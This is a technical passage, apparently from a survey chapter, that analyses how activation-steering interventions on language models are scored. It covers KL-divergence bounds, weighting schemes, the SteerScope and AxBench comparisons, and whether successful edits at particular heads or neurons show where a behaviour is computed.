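Let p be the original distribution, with probability p_c for the correct answer and a smaller probability p_w for the wrong one. At β = −1, the wrong answer has to at least draw level. Let r be the distribution that gives both answers √(p_c p_w), leaves every other token at its original value, and then divides everything by the total Z so that the probabilities add up to one. The total is

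Z = 1 − p_c − p_w + 2√(p_c p_w) = 1 − (√p_c − √p_w)²

For any edited distribution q, writing out the logarithms gives

KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ r) − ln Z + ½(q_w − q_c) · ln(p_c / p_w)

The term KL(q ‖ r) is never negative. The last term isn't negative either, provided the wrong answer is at least as probable as the correct one. Both are zero when q equals r, so the lowest possible divergence is

Least KL = −ln(1 − (√p_c − √p_w)²)

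| Case | p_c | p_w | Least KL for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate preference | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Same odds, but both answers are unlikely | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Average values for the smallest GPT-2 on the Anne and Tom task | 0.49 | 0.014 | 0.41 |
| Near certainty | 0.98 | 0.01 | 1.57 |

The minimum depends on how strongly the model prefers one answer and on how much probability the two answers have together. In the first two rows, the correct answer is three times as probable as the wrong one, but the minimum for a tie is about ten times as large in the first row because the two answers together have ten times the probability.

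Faithfulness scores are therefore not comparable across prompts on which the model has different levels of confidence. At β = −1, a divergence of 1 nat is more than the 0.11 needed to flip the answer in the first row, but less than the minimum needed in the last row. Similarly, a larger model that is more confident in its answers will look harder to steer faithfully than a smaller one, even if the edits disturb unrelated tokens no more. An average over many prompts will also depend mostly on those where the model is confident.

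Subtracting the minimum for each prompt would make the scores easier to compare. In the four-token example, the scalar that reverses the vocabulary scores 1.38 nats at β = −1, more than twelve times the minimum, so it clearly changes more than necessary. Treating the two answers as a single item, as suggested earlier, also works at any level of confidence.

The minimum divergence from the original distribution produces only a tie, and a decisive flip requires more. It never requires more than −ln(1 − p_c), because an edit with that divergence could satisfy any margin by deleting the correct answer and leaving all other tokens in their original proportions. This limit is 0.92 nats when the correct answer starts at a probability of 0.60 and 3.91 nats when it starts at 0.98. All these figures assume that the edit can produce any distribution. A real intervention has to act through the model's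 activations and may not get close to these figures.

### The combined objective

Stoehr and colleagues train their interventions on all three criteria at once by maximising

Ψ(θ) = E_m(θ) + λ_F F(θ) + λ_M M(θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, E_m is the hinge score with margin m, F is the faithfulness score, and M is minus the L1 norm. The weights λ_F and λ_M are zero or positive and set how much faithfulness and minimality count relative to effectiveness. With λ_F = 1, an edit that adds one nat of KL divergence has to reduce the shortfall by at least one logit to be worthwhile.

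The weights can determine whether training steers the model at all. Suppose each parameter in the four-token example directly shifts one logit. The smallest edit that produces a tie at β = −1 lowers the "Berlin" logit and raises the "Paris" logit by 0.55 each. This edit has E_0 = 0, F = −0.18 and M = −1.10, while making no edit gives E_0 = −1.10 and perfect scores on F and M.

| Weights | Ψ for the edit | Ψ for doing nothing |
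|---|---|---|
| λ_F = 1, λ_M = 0 | −0.18 | −1.10 |
| λ_F = 1, λ_M = 1 | −1.28 | −1.10 |
| λ_F = 10, λ_M = 0 | −1.84 | −1.10 |

The same weight λ_M can also penalize scalars and vectors very differently. On an activation of length 10, a scalar of 0.1 adds a vector of length 1, but the scalar's L1 norm is only 0.1. A steering vector of length 1, spread evenly over the 768 entries of an activation in the smallest GPT-2, has an L1 norm of 27.7. The penalty on the vector is therefore 277 times as large for an edit of the same size, so a fair comparison requires trying many values of λ_M for each kind of intervention.

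### The Pareto frontiers of 2024

Stoehr and colleagues did this with a grid search. They trained activation scalars and steering vectors on the smallest GPT-2, at the attention and MLP outputs of every layer and token position, using values of 0, 1, 10 and 100 for λ_F, λ_M and m. This gave 64 settings for each kind of intervention. They then looked for the Pareto frontier, the set of solutions that can't be improved on one criterion without getting worse on another. If one intervention has E_0 = −0.5 and F = −2 and another has E_0 = −0.6 and F = −3, the second is not on the frontier because the first is better on both.

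About half the points on the frontier for effectiveness and faithfulness were scalars, and half were steering vectors. About 85% of the points on the frontier for effectiveness and minimality were scalars. The steering vectors were generally more effective on the training prompts but probably overfitted. Stoehr and colleagues conclude that scalars steer these simple tasks about as well as vectors do, with far fewer parameters.

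The faithfulness result is more surprising than the minimality result, because scalars are so restricted that one might have expected them to need cruder edits to flip the answer. Their advantage on minimality is partly due to there being far fewer scalars than vector entries. For a 20-token prompt and two sites per layer, there are 480 scalars and 368,640 vector entries. To match even the least sparse set of scalars, training would have to push more than 99.8% of the vector entries below the threshold of 0.01.

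The share of points on a frontier is also a rough measure, because it depends on which settings the researchers tried and doesn't distinguish a method that supplies highly effective solutions from one that supplies many weak but sparse ones. Each of these frontiers also ignores one criterion. The scalar that reverses the whole vocabulary would have an excellent place on the frontier for effectiveness and minimality, at least on prompts the model gets right, although it was not available in this experiment, which did not modify the residual stream itself. Doing nothing is on both frontiers, because no intervention can be more faithful or more minimal. An intervention on a frontier is therefore not necessarily good, and someone still has to decide how much of one criterion to give up for another. For their other experiments, Stoehr and colleagues chose the settings case by case, based on the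 grid search and their goals for each experiment.

### Sums, harmonic means and gates

Researchers who need a single winner have to combine the criteria, and the rule they use can determine which intervention wins. The table gives invented scores for three interventions, where 1 is the best possible score. To pass the gate, an intervention must score at least 0.40 on effectiveness and at least 0.95 on faithfulness.

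| Intervention | Effectiveness | Faithfulness | Average | Harmonic mean | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.775 | 0.735 | Fail |
| B | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.765 | 0.765 | Fail |
| C | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.735 | 0.660 | Pass |

All three are on the Pareto frontier, and each wins under one rule.

A weighted sum, such as an average, is meant to let a gain on one criterion offset a loss on another, but this can hide a serious failure behind a large success. It can also miss good compromises. Suppose one intervention has an effectiveness loss of 0 and a side-effect score of 10, another has 10 and 0, and a third has 6 on both. The third never has the lowest sum, whatever the weights, even though neither of the others beats it on both criteria.

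The weight is easier to justify when it has a clear interpretation. Entesari and colleagues note that maximising the reward minus λ times the KL divergence is equivalent to finding the steered model closest to an ideal distribution, in which better-rewarded responses are more probable than in the original model. Lowering λ makes this ideal distribution favour high rewards more strongly and moves it further from the original. The user still has to choose λ, but can see which distribution the steered model is meant to approximate.

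The harmonic mean punishes imbalance. Canby and colleagues used it to score edits with probes, and Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, used it to compare steering methods on free text. They tried to make two Gemma 2 models write about 500 concepts for each layer tested. A language model gave every response 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is

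3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

and it is 0 if any of the three is 0. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 0 would have an ordinary average of 1.33, but its harmonic mean is 0. Doing nothing also scores close to 0, because the concept rarely appears by chance.

For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions, then tested the strength with the best overall score on five other instructions. Prompting averaged 0.89 across the models and layers. The best activation method, ReFT-r1, which trains one direction to both detect and produce the concept, averaged 0.54. Adding the difference between two average activations scored 0.24, and sparse autoencoders scored 0.17. *AxBench* became well known for concluding that sparse autoencoders could not compete with simple baselines, but *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that they can outperform such baselines.

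The low averages mean that many responses scored 0. The lowest possible score above 0 is 1, for a response with 1 on every quality. An average of 0.17 therefore means that at most 17% of the responses scored above 0, so at least 83% had a 0 for concept, instruction or fluency. The average doesn't show which of these was 0, so a method too weak to express any concept can have the same average as one that turns the text into nonsense, though these problems need opposite remedies. Wu and colleagues therefore also plotted concept scores against instruction scores. Raising the steering strength always made the responses less relevant to the instruction. In the earlier layers, it made the concept score rise and then fall, so beyond a certain point stronger steering lowered both scores.

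The harmonic mean also leaves out side effects that its component scores don't measure. A fluent, relevant response about the right concept scores 2 even if the edit has made the model more willing to help with a crime.

With gates, such as the pass-or-fail tests of Ding and colleagues, a strong effect can't make up for serious damage, but the results don't show how close a method came to each threshold. In the invented example, a faithfulness of 0.94 would fail and 0.96 would pass, although the difference might be noise.

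Dividing the side effects by the intended effect gives a single score without explicit weights or thresholds, but it favours very weak interventions. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) includes a score of this kind, the KL divergence per unit of effect. For small edits, the effect grows in proportion to the strength but the divergence grows with its square, so halving the strength roughly halves the ratio. An intervention can therefore score better the closer it comes to doing nothing. The ratio is useful for comparing interventions only if they have about the same effect or about the same divergence.

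### Comparing interventions at equal side effect

Limiting side effects to a fixed level avoids this problem. Suppose direction A raises the logit difference by β at a KL of 0.04β², and direction B raises it by 2β at a KL of 0.36β². At β = 1, B has twice the effect of A. If both are limited to a KL of 0.04, A can still be applied at β = 1 and raises the logit difference by 1, while B can only be applied at β = 1/3 and raises it by 0.67.

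Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, used this approach to test whether the direction that best detects a concept is also the best one for steering. They studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. For each concept, they took the difference Δμ between the average activations for the two classes of text, such as true and false answers, and built a family of directions proportional to

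(Σ + γI)⁻¹ Δμ

The matrix Σ describes how much the activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When γ is very large, the direction is the mean difference, which is a common steering vector. As γ gets smaller, the formula gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class differ widely, which makes the result a better probe.

Sadeghi and Becker steered with every direction at six strengths and measured the average KL divergence on 200 neutral Wikipedia sentences. They then interpolated between the measured strengths to estimate each direction's effect at the same divergence. For each model and concept, they set this divergence budget to the divergence that the mean difference caused at one chosen strength. The budgets were small, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats.

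The best probe was not the best steering direction in any of the six combinations of model and concept. Probing worked best when γ was roughly equal to the average variance within a class, while steering worked best with a γ 10 to 316 times as large. For truthfulness, a direction close to the best probe moved the answer only 21% to 64% as far as the mean difference did at the same side effect. It disturbed neutral text less, so a push 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard had the same side effect, but the extra strength didn't make up for the less useful direction.

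For sentiment, a direction between the two extremes steered 27% to 56% more strongly than the mean difference. When Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for probing and steering, this gain disappeared in two models and shrank in the third. The separation between the best probe and the best steering direction was more robust, remaining in all six combinations.

A single budget could mislead if one direction were better for weak steering and another for strong steering. Sadeghi and Becker therefore repeated the comparison with budgets from a quarter to four times the original, and the best steering direction always stayed well towards the mean difference. The choice of neutral text is harder to check. They acknowledge that the budget covers only the next token after neutral sentences, not the task prompts or longer continuations. Two directions with the same KL on Wikipedia could therefore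 have very different effects on refusals or on the other answers to a question. Siu and colleagues' KL filter on everyday instructions had the same limitation and missed considerable side effects.

*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) also considers minimality. It compares interventions on a route-choosing model in a small grid world, and reports each one's parameter count alongside its effect at a common KL target of 0.1. A quadratic approximation gives the required strength β without a search. If the divergence is about ½β²vᵀFv, where F is the Fisher matrix, then β = √(0.2 / vᵀFv). This is accurate only while the approximation holds, so the study also measures the divergence each method actually reaches.

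### Prompting and activation steering in SteerScope

Comparing methods at a fixed budget shows only one point on each method's trade-off curve, but a user may want to see the full range of trade-offs. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026) introduces SteerScope, an evaluation suite for measuring that range, and uses it to compare 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Of the suite's 15 metrics, one measures how clearly the target concept appears in the response, eleven measure side effects, and three measure how well the method works in other languages and how much it depends on its training data.

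The eleven side-effect metrics cover relevance, fluency, knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, precise instruction-following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, compliance with harmful requests and unnecessary refusals. For each one, SteerScope measures how much worse the steered model does than the unsteered model, as a fraction of the metric's full range. The composite score is the plain average of these results, so a score of 0.10 means the metrics worsened by an average of ten percentage points.

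The composite score is the basis for the finding, mentioned earlier, that no activation method was more effective than prompting without also having greater side effects. In the prompting baseline, a language model writes a short instruction for each concept, and the instruction is placed before the question. Side effects generally grew with steering strength, but at low strengths, steering in some directions slightly improved MMLU scores. In the 2B model, reversing the direction eliminated these gains or turned them into losses, so a small random disturbance probably doesn't explain them.

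This result does not make prompting the best choice in every case, because some methods have a stronger effect, though with side effects. The most prominent is A-PSR, which adds a learned direction at every layer and adjusts its strength for each token. At its selected strength, it raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one, on a scale from 0 to 2, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Someone who needs a stronger effect than prompting can provide may accept those side effects.

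A-PSR scores best on the harmonic mean from *AxBench*. The table shows changes from the unsteered model for 50 concepts in English, with each score on a scale from 0 to 2.

| Change | 2B: prompting | 2B: A-PSR | 9B: prompting | 9B: A-PSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in concept score | 0.96 | 1.31 | 1.08 | 1.41 |
| Loss of relevance | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Loss of fluency | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
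| Gain in harmonic mean | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.18 |

In the smaller model, A-PSR did better than prompting on the harmonic mean because its concept score rose so much, even though its responses were over four times as likely to lose relevance points, assuming each loss is one point. Adding the gain and subtracting the losses instead would put prompting ahead in that model, with 0.83 against 0.76 for A-PSR, but not in the larger one. With 24 training examples per concept instead of 144, A-PSR's gain in the harmonic mean fell below that of prompting in both models.

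### How the average affects the verdict

The composite score also has weaknesses because it averages the changes in eleven metrics. If compliance with harmful requests rises by 33 percentage points and nothing else changes, the composite is 0.03, the same as if every metric had worsened by three points. Improvements can also cancel harm. If one metric worsens by 22 points, another improves by 22 and the other nine stay the same, the composite is 0. Siu and colleagues' entanglement measure, which squares the changes, averages them and takes the square root, would give 9.4 points.

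The two safety metrics on refusals are particularly at risk of cancelling each other out. A model that refuses more of everything complies with fewer harmful requests but also turns down more harmless ones. If harmful compliance falls by ten points and unnecessary refusals rise by ten, the composite stays the same, although users would notice the difference. The metric for unnecessary refusals also ranked the methods differently from most other metrics, so an average can easily hide unnecessary refusals.

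*Does Steering Break Your Model?* tests whether its result depends on equal weights by drawing one million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. It checks how often prompting remains unbeaten, meaning no alternative has both a stronger effect and a lower composite.

| Random weights | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100% | 100% |
| Any combination equally likely | 99.8% | 99.9% |
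| Mostly on a few metrics | 88.6% | 92.1% |

The verdict is therefore robust for someone who cares about many side effects at once, but less certain for someone who cares about only one or two, because some alternative beat prompting in 8% to 11% of those cases. For a user who mainly needs to preserve mathematical ability, for example, the mathematics results are a better guide than the composite.

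Reweighting can't correct for side effects missing from the list, such as sycophancy, or for the choice of layer. SteerScope applies all single-layer interventions at layer 20, about three quarters of the way through the smaller model and halfway through the larger one. Some of the methods were designed for that layer, but others may be at a disadvantage. In Wu and colleagues' results for Gemma-2-2B, adding the difference between average activations scored 0.30 at layer 10 and 0.18 at layer 20.

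The trade-off can also get worse when the prompts are in another language. With instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, most methods made the 2B model express the concept about as strongly as in English. But of the 13 methods with a reasonably large effect in English, 11 reduced relevance more in the other languages, and 9 reduced fluency more. For the difference between average activations, the gain in concept score stayed at 0.31, while the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61. A strength chosen on English prompts can be too high for other languages, even when the intended effect looks unchanged.

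None of SteerScope's 15 metrics measures minimality. The paper does not distinguish A-PSR, which changes activations at every layer, from a method that changes them at only one layer, so its results are more useful for choosing how to control a model than for choosing an intervention to study.

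## Whether passing the three tests shows where a behaviour is computed

Researchers often use successful interventions to infer where a model represents something. For example, if changing a few attention heads makes a model more truthful, they may conclude that the model represents truthfulness in those heads. High scores for effectiveness, faithfulness and minimality make such a conclusion, known as a localization claim, more plausible, but the three tests do not include a comparison that the claim depends on.

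### The missing premise

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An edit at a particular location changes the behaviour as predicted.
2. The edit disturbs little else.
3. The edit is small.
4. Therefore, the model encodes or computes the behaviour at that location.

The second premise rules out general damage, and the third rules out edits so extensive that they could produce almost any behaviour. But all three premises concern a single location, and the conclusion also requires that edits elsewhere would not work as well. In the earlier example of two parallel circuits, a scalar on either circuit could flip the answer, so a researcher who tried only one might wrongly conclude that that circuit alone produces the answer.

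How strongly a successful edit supports the claim that a behaviour is computed at the edited location depends on how often such edits succeed at the wrong location. Suppose a model has 1,024 attention heads, only one computes the behaviour, and an edit there always works. If edits also work at 20% of the other heads, a success at a randomly chosen head raises the probability that it is the right one from about 0.1% to about 0.5%. If edits work at only 0.1% of the other heads, the same success raises it to about 50%. A good prior reason for choosing the head would increase these figures, but much of the support would come from that reason rather than from the edit.

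Localization claims also vary in strength. Wang and Veitch (2025) point out in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* that any successful edit proves the weakest claim, that changing this location can change the behaviour. The strongest claim is that the location is unique, or at least necessary. Someone who wanted to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few attention heads would need the strongest claim to be true.

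### What learned scalars highlight

Stoehr and colleagues found some evidence that their scalars show where a model computes a behaviour. In GPT2-XL, they trained scalars on the residual stream for a sentence in which "Tom" was the correct answer and "Anne" the wrong one. The scalars strengthened the activations at "Tom" around layers 15 to 20 and weakened those at "Anne". Dynamic scalars, trained on the smallest GPT-2, picked out the correct answer even when it appeared in a different position.

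However, training rewards anything that raises the correct answer's logit, and amplifying the place where the answer appears in the prompt might do this even if the model normally relies on something else. Agreement with other methods is therefore more informative. In Pythia-1.4B, earlier researchers used direct logit attribution to identify a "memory head" in layer 16. Stoehr and colleagues' scalars were large for similar heads, but also for heads in lower layers, which direct logit attribution rarely highlights. In the smallest GPT-2, their scalars and another earlier study singled out similar heads for the prompt "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". These are case studies, so they don't show how often the methods disagree.

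*Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) made a broader comparison using a related kind of scalar, a gate between 0 and 1 for each attention head in four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A gate can weaken a head or switch it off, but cannot amplify or reverse it. They trained the gates to make the correct text more probable, then continued training with a slight pressure towards 0. A head counts as facilitating the task if its gate stays at 0.5 or above despite this pressure.

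In one of the four models, heads that activation patching had linked to a task scored significantly higher than other heads. But Nam and colleagues used each head's highest score from 10 or 20 training runs for this comparison, because a head could matter in one run and not in another. The table shows the share of heads that facilitated each kind of task, as a range across the four models.

| Task | In all ten runs | In at least one run |
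|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 67.9–72.8% |
| Common sense | 3.0–18.7% | 56.6–75.4% |
| Mathematics | 18.3–38.3% | 74.4–81.1% |

For syntax, most heads that look important in one run are probably dispensable in another. Results for mathematics are more consistent across runs, perhaps because it needs more of the heads at once. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several sets of heads that overlap little, each sufficient for a task.

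### Steering vectors that change direction

When Stoehr and colleagues refitted their steering vectors, the directions changed, but the pattern of lengths across locations was more consistent. This shows that training tends to settle on the same locations, but not that vectors restricted to other locations would fail.

The directions can differ because many vectors have the same effect on the answer. Suppose adding (x, y, z) to a toy activation raises the logit difference by 2x + y. Then (1, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 5) all raise it by 2, although the first two are at right angles.

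Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give the general argument. Let J be the Jacobian that describes how small changes in the activation change the logits, and let v₀ be a direction with Jv₀ = 0. Then

J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect when the edit is small. However, the Jacobian varies from prompt to prompt, so the two vectors are fully interchangeable only if v₀ has no effect on any prompt.

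They also compared vectors from two extraction methods for five traits, such as politeness, in two models. The cosine similarity of the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet the trait scores of the resulting texts never differed by more than about a quarter of a standard deviation. This result is only suggestive, because two vectors that hardly steered the model would also produce similar texts. They also found little change when they added random vectors of length 1 to the steering vector, but that test is weak because such a vector may be tiny compared with the activation.

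### Random heads with optimized edits

Wang and Veitch tested the missing premise. They started with inference-time intervention, a method that adds vectors to selected attention heads to make a model more truthful. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads across 32 layers, and questions from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of misconceptions.

The experiment had four steps:

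1. They trained a probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes.
2. At each selected head, they added a vector based on the difference between the average activations for true and false answers. Language models judged the new answers, and the main score was average truthfulness multiplied by average informativeness.
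3. They repeated the second step with 16 random sets of 16 heads. The heads selected by probes did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and the random sets often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness.
4. They replaced the simple edit with an optimized one and compared the same sets of heads again.

The evidence for localization after the third step is weaker than it looks, because the same activation data determined both the choice of heads and the vectors. If a head's activations barely distinguish true from false answers, the difference between the two averages is mostly noise, so the simple edit may fail at that head even if a better edit would work.

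The optimized edit changes the residual stream at each layer by

(a · o) × sum over the selected heads of W_h b_h

Here o contains the outputs of all heads in the layer, and W_h maps head h's output into the residual stream. The vectors a and b_h are learned. Each b_h acts as a steering vector for one head, and a · o sets its strength at each token. Training raised the probability of true answers relative to false ones, up to a limit.

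With these edits, the 16 heads selected by probes did about as well as the same training applied to all heads, which Wang and Veitch treated as the best achievable result. The random sets often did just as well. Wang and Veitch then tried 24 single heads chosen at random. Five of them matched the result for all heads, and none of those five had high probe accuracy.

Five out of 24 is 21%, close to the 20% in the earlier calculation. At that rate, about 200 of the 1,024 heads would work, although the sample is so small that the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 70 to 430. A successful optimized edit at one head is therefore very weak evidence that truthfulness is located there.

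The edit changes only the selected heads, but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. Editing a random head could therefore add information about truthfulness that comes from other heads, which complicates the conclusion above. A stricter version would calculate the edit's strength using only the heads it changes.

Optimization can make a head do something it never normally does, so the success of optimized edits at random heads doesn't prove that truthfulness has no special location. For the same reason, the success of optimized edits at heads selected by probes can't be evidence for localization.

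The one difference Wang and Veitch still found was on multiple-choice questions, where the heads selected by probes kept a slight advantage even with optimized edits, though a smaller one than with simple edits. These heads may therefore have a special role in the probabilities the model assigns to ready-made answers, but not in what it writes. Wang and Veitch caution that the result is not rigorous evidence even for this narrower kind of localization.

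### When the choice of heads matters

Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LoFiT*, had found a clearer advantage for selected heads, also using trained edits. They first learned a scaling factor for every entry of every head's output, which resembles activation scaling at a finer level. They selected the 3% of heads with the largest factors, discarded the factors, and trained a vector to add to each selected head's output. Besides TruthfulQA, they tested reasoning about altered facts (MQuAKE) and family relationships (CLUTRR). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three models with 7 to 13 billion parameters.

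| Heads | TruthfulQA | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unedited model) | 29.7 | 22.5 | 63.2 | 38.5 |
| Random | 52.0 | 68.1 | 88.2 | 69.4 |
| Selected by probes | 56.8 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 71.9 |
| Selected by scaling factors | 58.4 | 73.0 | 88.7 | 73.4 |

Learned scaling factors therefore carry some information about where to intervene, which supports Stoehr and colleagues' use of scalars. The advantage was about six points on TruthfulQA and five on MQuAKE, but negligible on CLUTRR. The TruthfulQA scores come from multiple-choice questions, where Wang and Veitch also found a small advantage.

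Random heads still achieved 89% of the selected heads' average improvement, gaining 31 points rather than 35. A researcher who tested only the selected heads might attribute the whole gain to a good choice of location.

### Tracing facts and rewriting them

An earlier paper, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), found a similar gap between localization and editing for facts, although it changed weights instead of activations. It studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly, and located each one with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt such as "Paris is located in", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. It then restores the original activations at a few layers and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns.

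Hase et al. (2023) tested whether facts are easiest to edit at the layers where causal tracing locates them. They edited the facts with ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP block to make the model give a chosen false answer. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

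A ceiling effect may exaggerate the contrast. ROME achieved more than 96% of the maximum possible change at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these tests, the layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

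Tracing helped most when the edited model had to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task that closely matches the tracing procedure. Even there, it added only about 3 points. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the model has built up in others. They don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. It may correctly show where the model carries a fact without showing the best place to change it.

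Localization sometimes helps with weight edits. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), edits aimed at the computations behind AI agents' failures beat the default method in all three runs on a Qwen model. In the other four model families, they failed or gave unstable results.

### Alternative sets of neurons and connections

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how many alternatives exist within a selected group of neurons. The test used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", where a model has to identify Simba and then name Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their values at the last token with their values when the model was given only the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made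 the model prefer the intermediate answer, here "Simba", on 28 of 32 questions, while replacing the values of 12 random neurons never did.

Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested them all. The smallest subset that flipped the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and model. On 17 of the 28 questions, two subsets with no neuron in common could each flip the answer. Neurons outside the 12 might work too, so this count is a lower bound on the number of alternatives in the whole model.

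Alternatives were more common when the model's initial preference was weaker. They existed on 13 of 15 questions with an initial logit difference below 4, but on only 4 of 13 with a larger difference. Yavuz chose this cut-off after looking at the data, but the pattern is plausible because a weak preference is easier to overturn. Whether a group of neurons looks unique may therefore depend partly on how strong the model's initial preference is.

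The selected neurons transferred to other wordings, with the subsets ranking in almost the same order by effect on rephrased questions (rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98). On different questions, the same neurons typically removed only 9% to 18% of the initial logit difference, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question. This supports a link between the neurons and that particular question, even where the neurons aren't unique.

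A separate experiment shows that random neurons can be too weak a comparison. In a model with 0.6 billion parameters, setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the logit difference on questions about capitals by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The effect of the selected neurons also held on new questions. But replacing their values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the values hardly varied between questions. The model depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

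Whole circuits can have alternatives too. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for circuits in GPT-2, penalising overlap with those already found. For the sentences about Anne and Tom, they found two circuits with 1,158 and 1,289 connections. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit ranked the correct name above the other on every prompt. The two circuits shared only 96 connections, about twice the 46 expected by chance. Twenty circuits together used 7,382 connections, but only 11 were in all twenty.

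Chen and colleagues argue that such circuits are active when the model runs normally, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. Their tests don't fully establish this, because each circuit ran with the rest of the model switched off. The accuracy test is also easy to pass, since it depends only on which of two names is more probable.

A stricter test reduced the number of alternatives. Chen and colleagues used another search method with two different training objectives, and measured the overlap between two circuits as the share of their combined connections that appeared in both. The least similar pair of circuits had an overlap of 6% when the objective covered only the task, and 34% when it was the KL divergence over the whole vocabulary. Requiring faithfulness for all tokens may therefore make a localization claim more credible, but it doesn't guarantee a unique location.

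### Steering compared with the model's own activations

An edit may also work by putting the model into a state that it never reaches by itself. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) tested this with function vectors, which are averaged attention-head outputs. The task was to turn present-tense verbs into the past tense in Qwen2.5-7B, and to translate English words into Spanish in Llama-3.1-8B.

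For each of 64 new questions per model, they wrote one prompt with ten correct examples and another with the same answers shuffled among the examples. They tried to restore the correct behaviour on the shuffled prompt by changing the activation at the last token. As a reference, they copied in the activations from the correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. The table shows how much each edit shifted the model towards the right answer, as a share of the reference effect.

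| Edit to the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-prompt activations at all remaining layers | 1 | 1 |
| Correct-prompt activation at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector at its usual length | 0.544 | 0.824 |
| Function vector at the natural length | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Another task's function vector, at the usual length | 0.665 | −0.028 |
| Random vector, at the usual length | 0.175 | −0.316 |

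The natural length is the distance between the activations for the correct and shuffled prompts at that layer. The function vectors that worked were 77 times the median natural length in Qwen and 26 times in Llama. Shortening them to the natural length removed nearly all of their effect, and so did replacing them with the model's own activation from the correct prompt. In Qwen, another task's vector worked at least as well as the right one, so the effect there wasn't specific to the task.

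The source of the vectors may explain part of this. They came from heads in layers 16 to 18 of Qwen and layer 13 of Llama, but Shih and colleagues added them at layers 7 and 8. By those layers, the model may not yet have produced information about the task at the last token. If so, the edit succeeded at an earlier layer than the one where the model normally produces this information.

The one-layer patch failed, but that doesn't show the layer is irrelevant, because the earlier tokens still came from the shuffled prompt and could carry wrong information to later layers. Shih and colleagues also tested only one task and layer per model, chosen because steering worked well there.

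They also give an example in which an edit did change something the model uses. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a bit (0 or 1) that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activation, left the written text unchanged, and checked whether the model applied the next move to the altered state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in another, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When they changed the next move, the model's answer changed accordingly, which could not happen if the edit merely pushed the model towards one particular answer.

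In the first version of the task, a function vector also produced the desired next state in 64% of cases. But at most 13.4% of its squared length lay in the directions that Shih and colleagues identified as carrying the state. Two edits can therefore have fairly similar results while changing the activation in largely different ways.

### Tests that would support a localization claim

The most direct test is to compare the selected locations with random ones whose edits are trained equally well. For activation scalars, a researcher could take the ten points with the largest scalars, retrain only those ten, and compare them with 19 sets of ten scalars trained at random points. Luck would make the selected points beat all 19 sets on new prompts only one time in 20. To test single points, the researcher could train a scalar at every point and see how many work, since a 19-token prompt in GPT2-XL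 has only 912 points at each site.

Doing better than random locations doesn't show that only the selected points work, because a small sample may miss other good locations if they are rare. The researcher could test this by excluding the selected points and training again. If a different set works equally well, the original points are not necessary. If none does, that supports the claim that they are, although the search may have missed a set that works.

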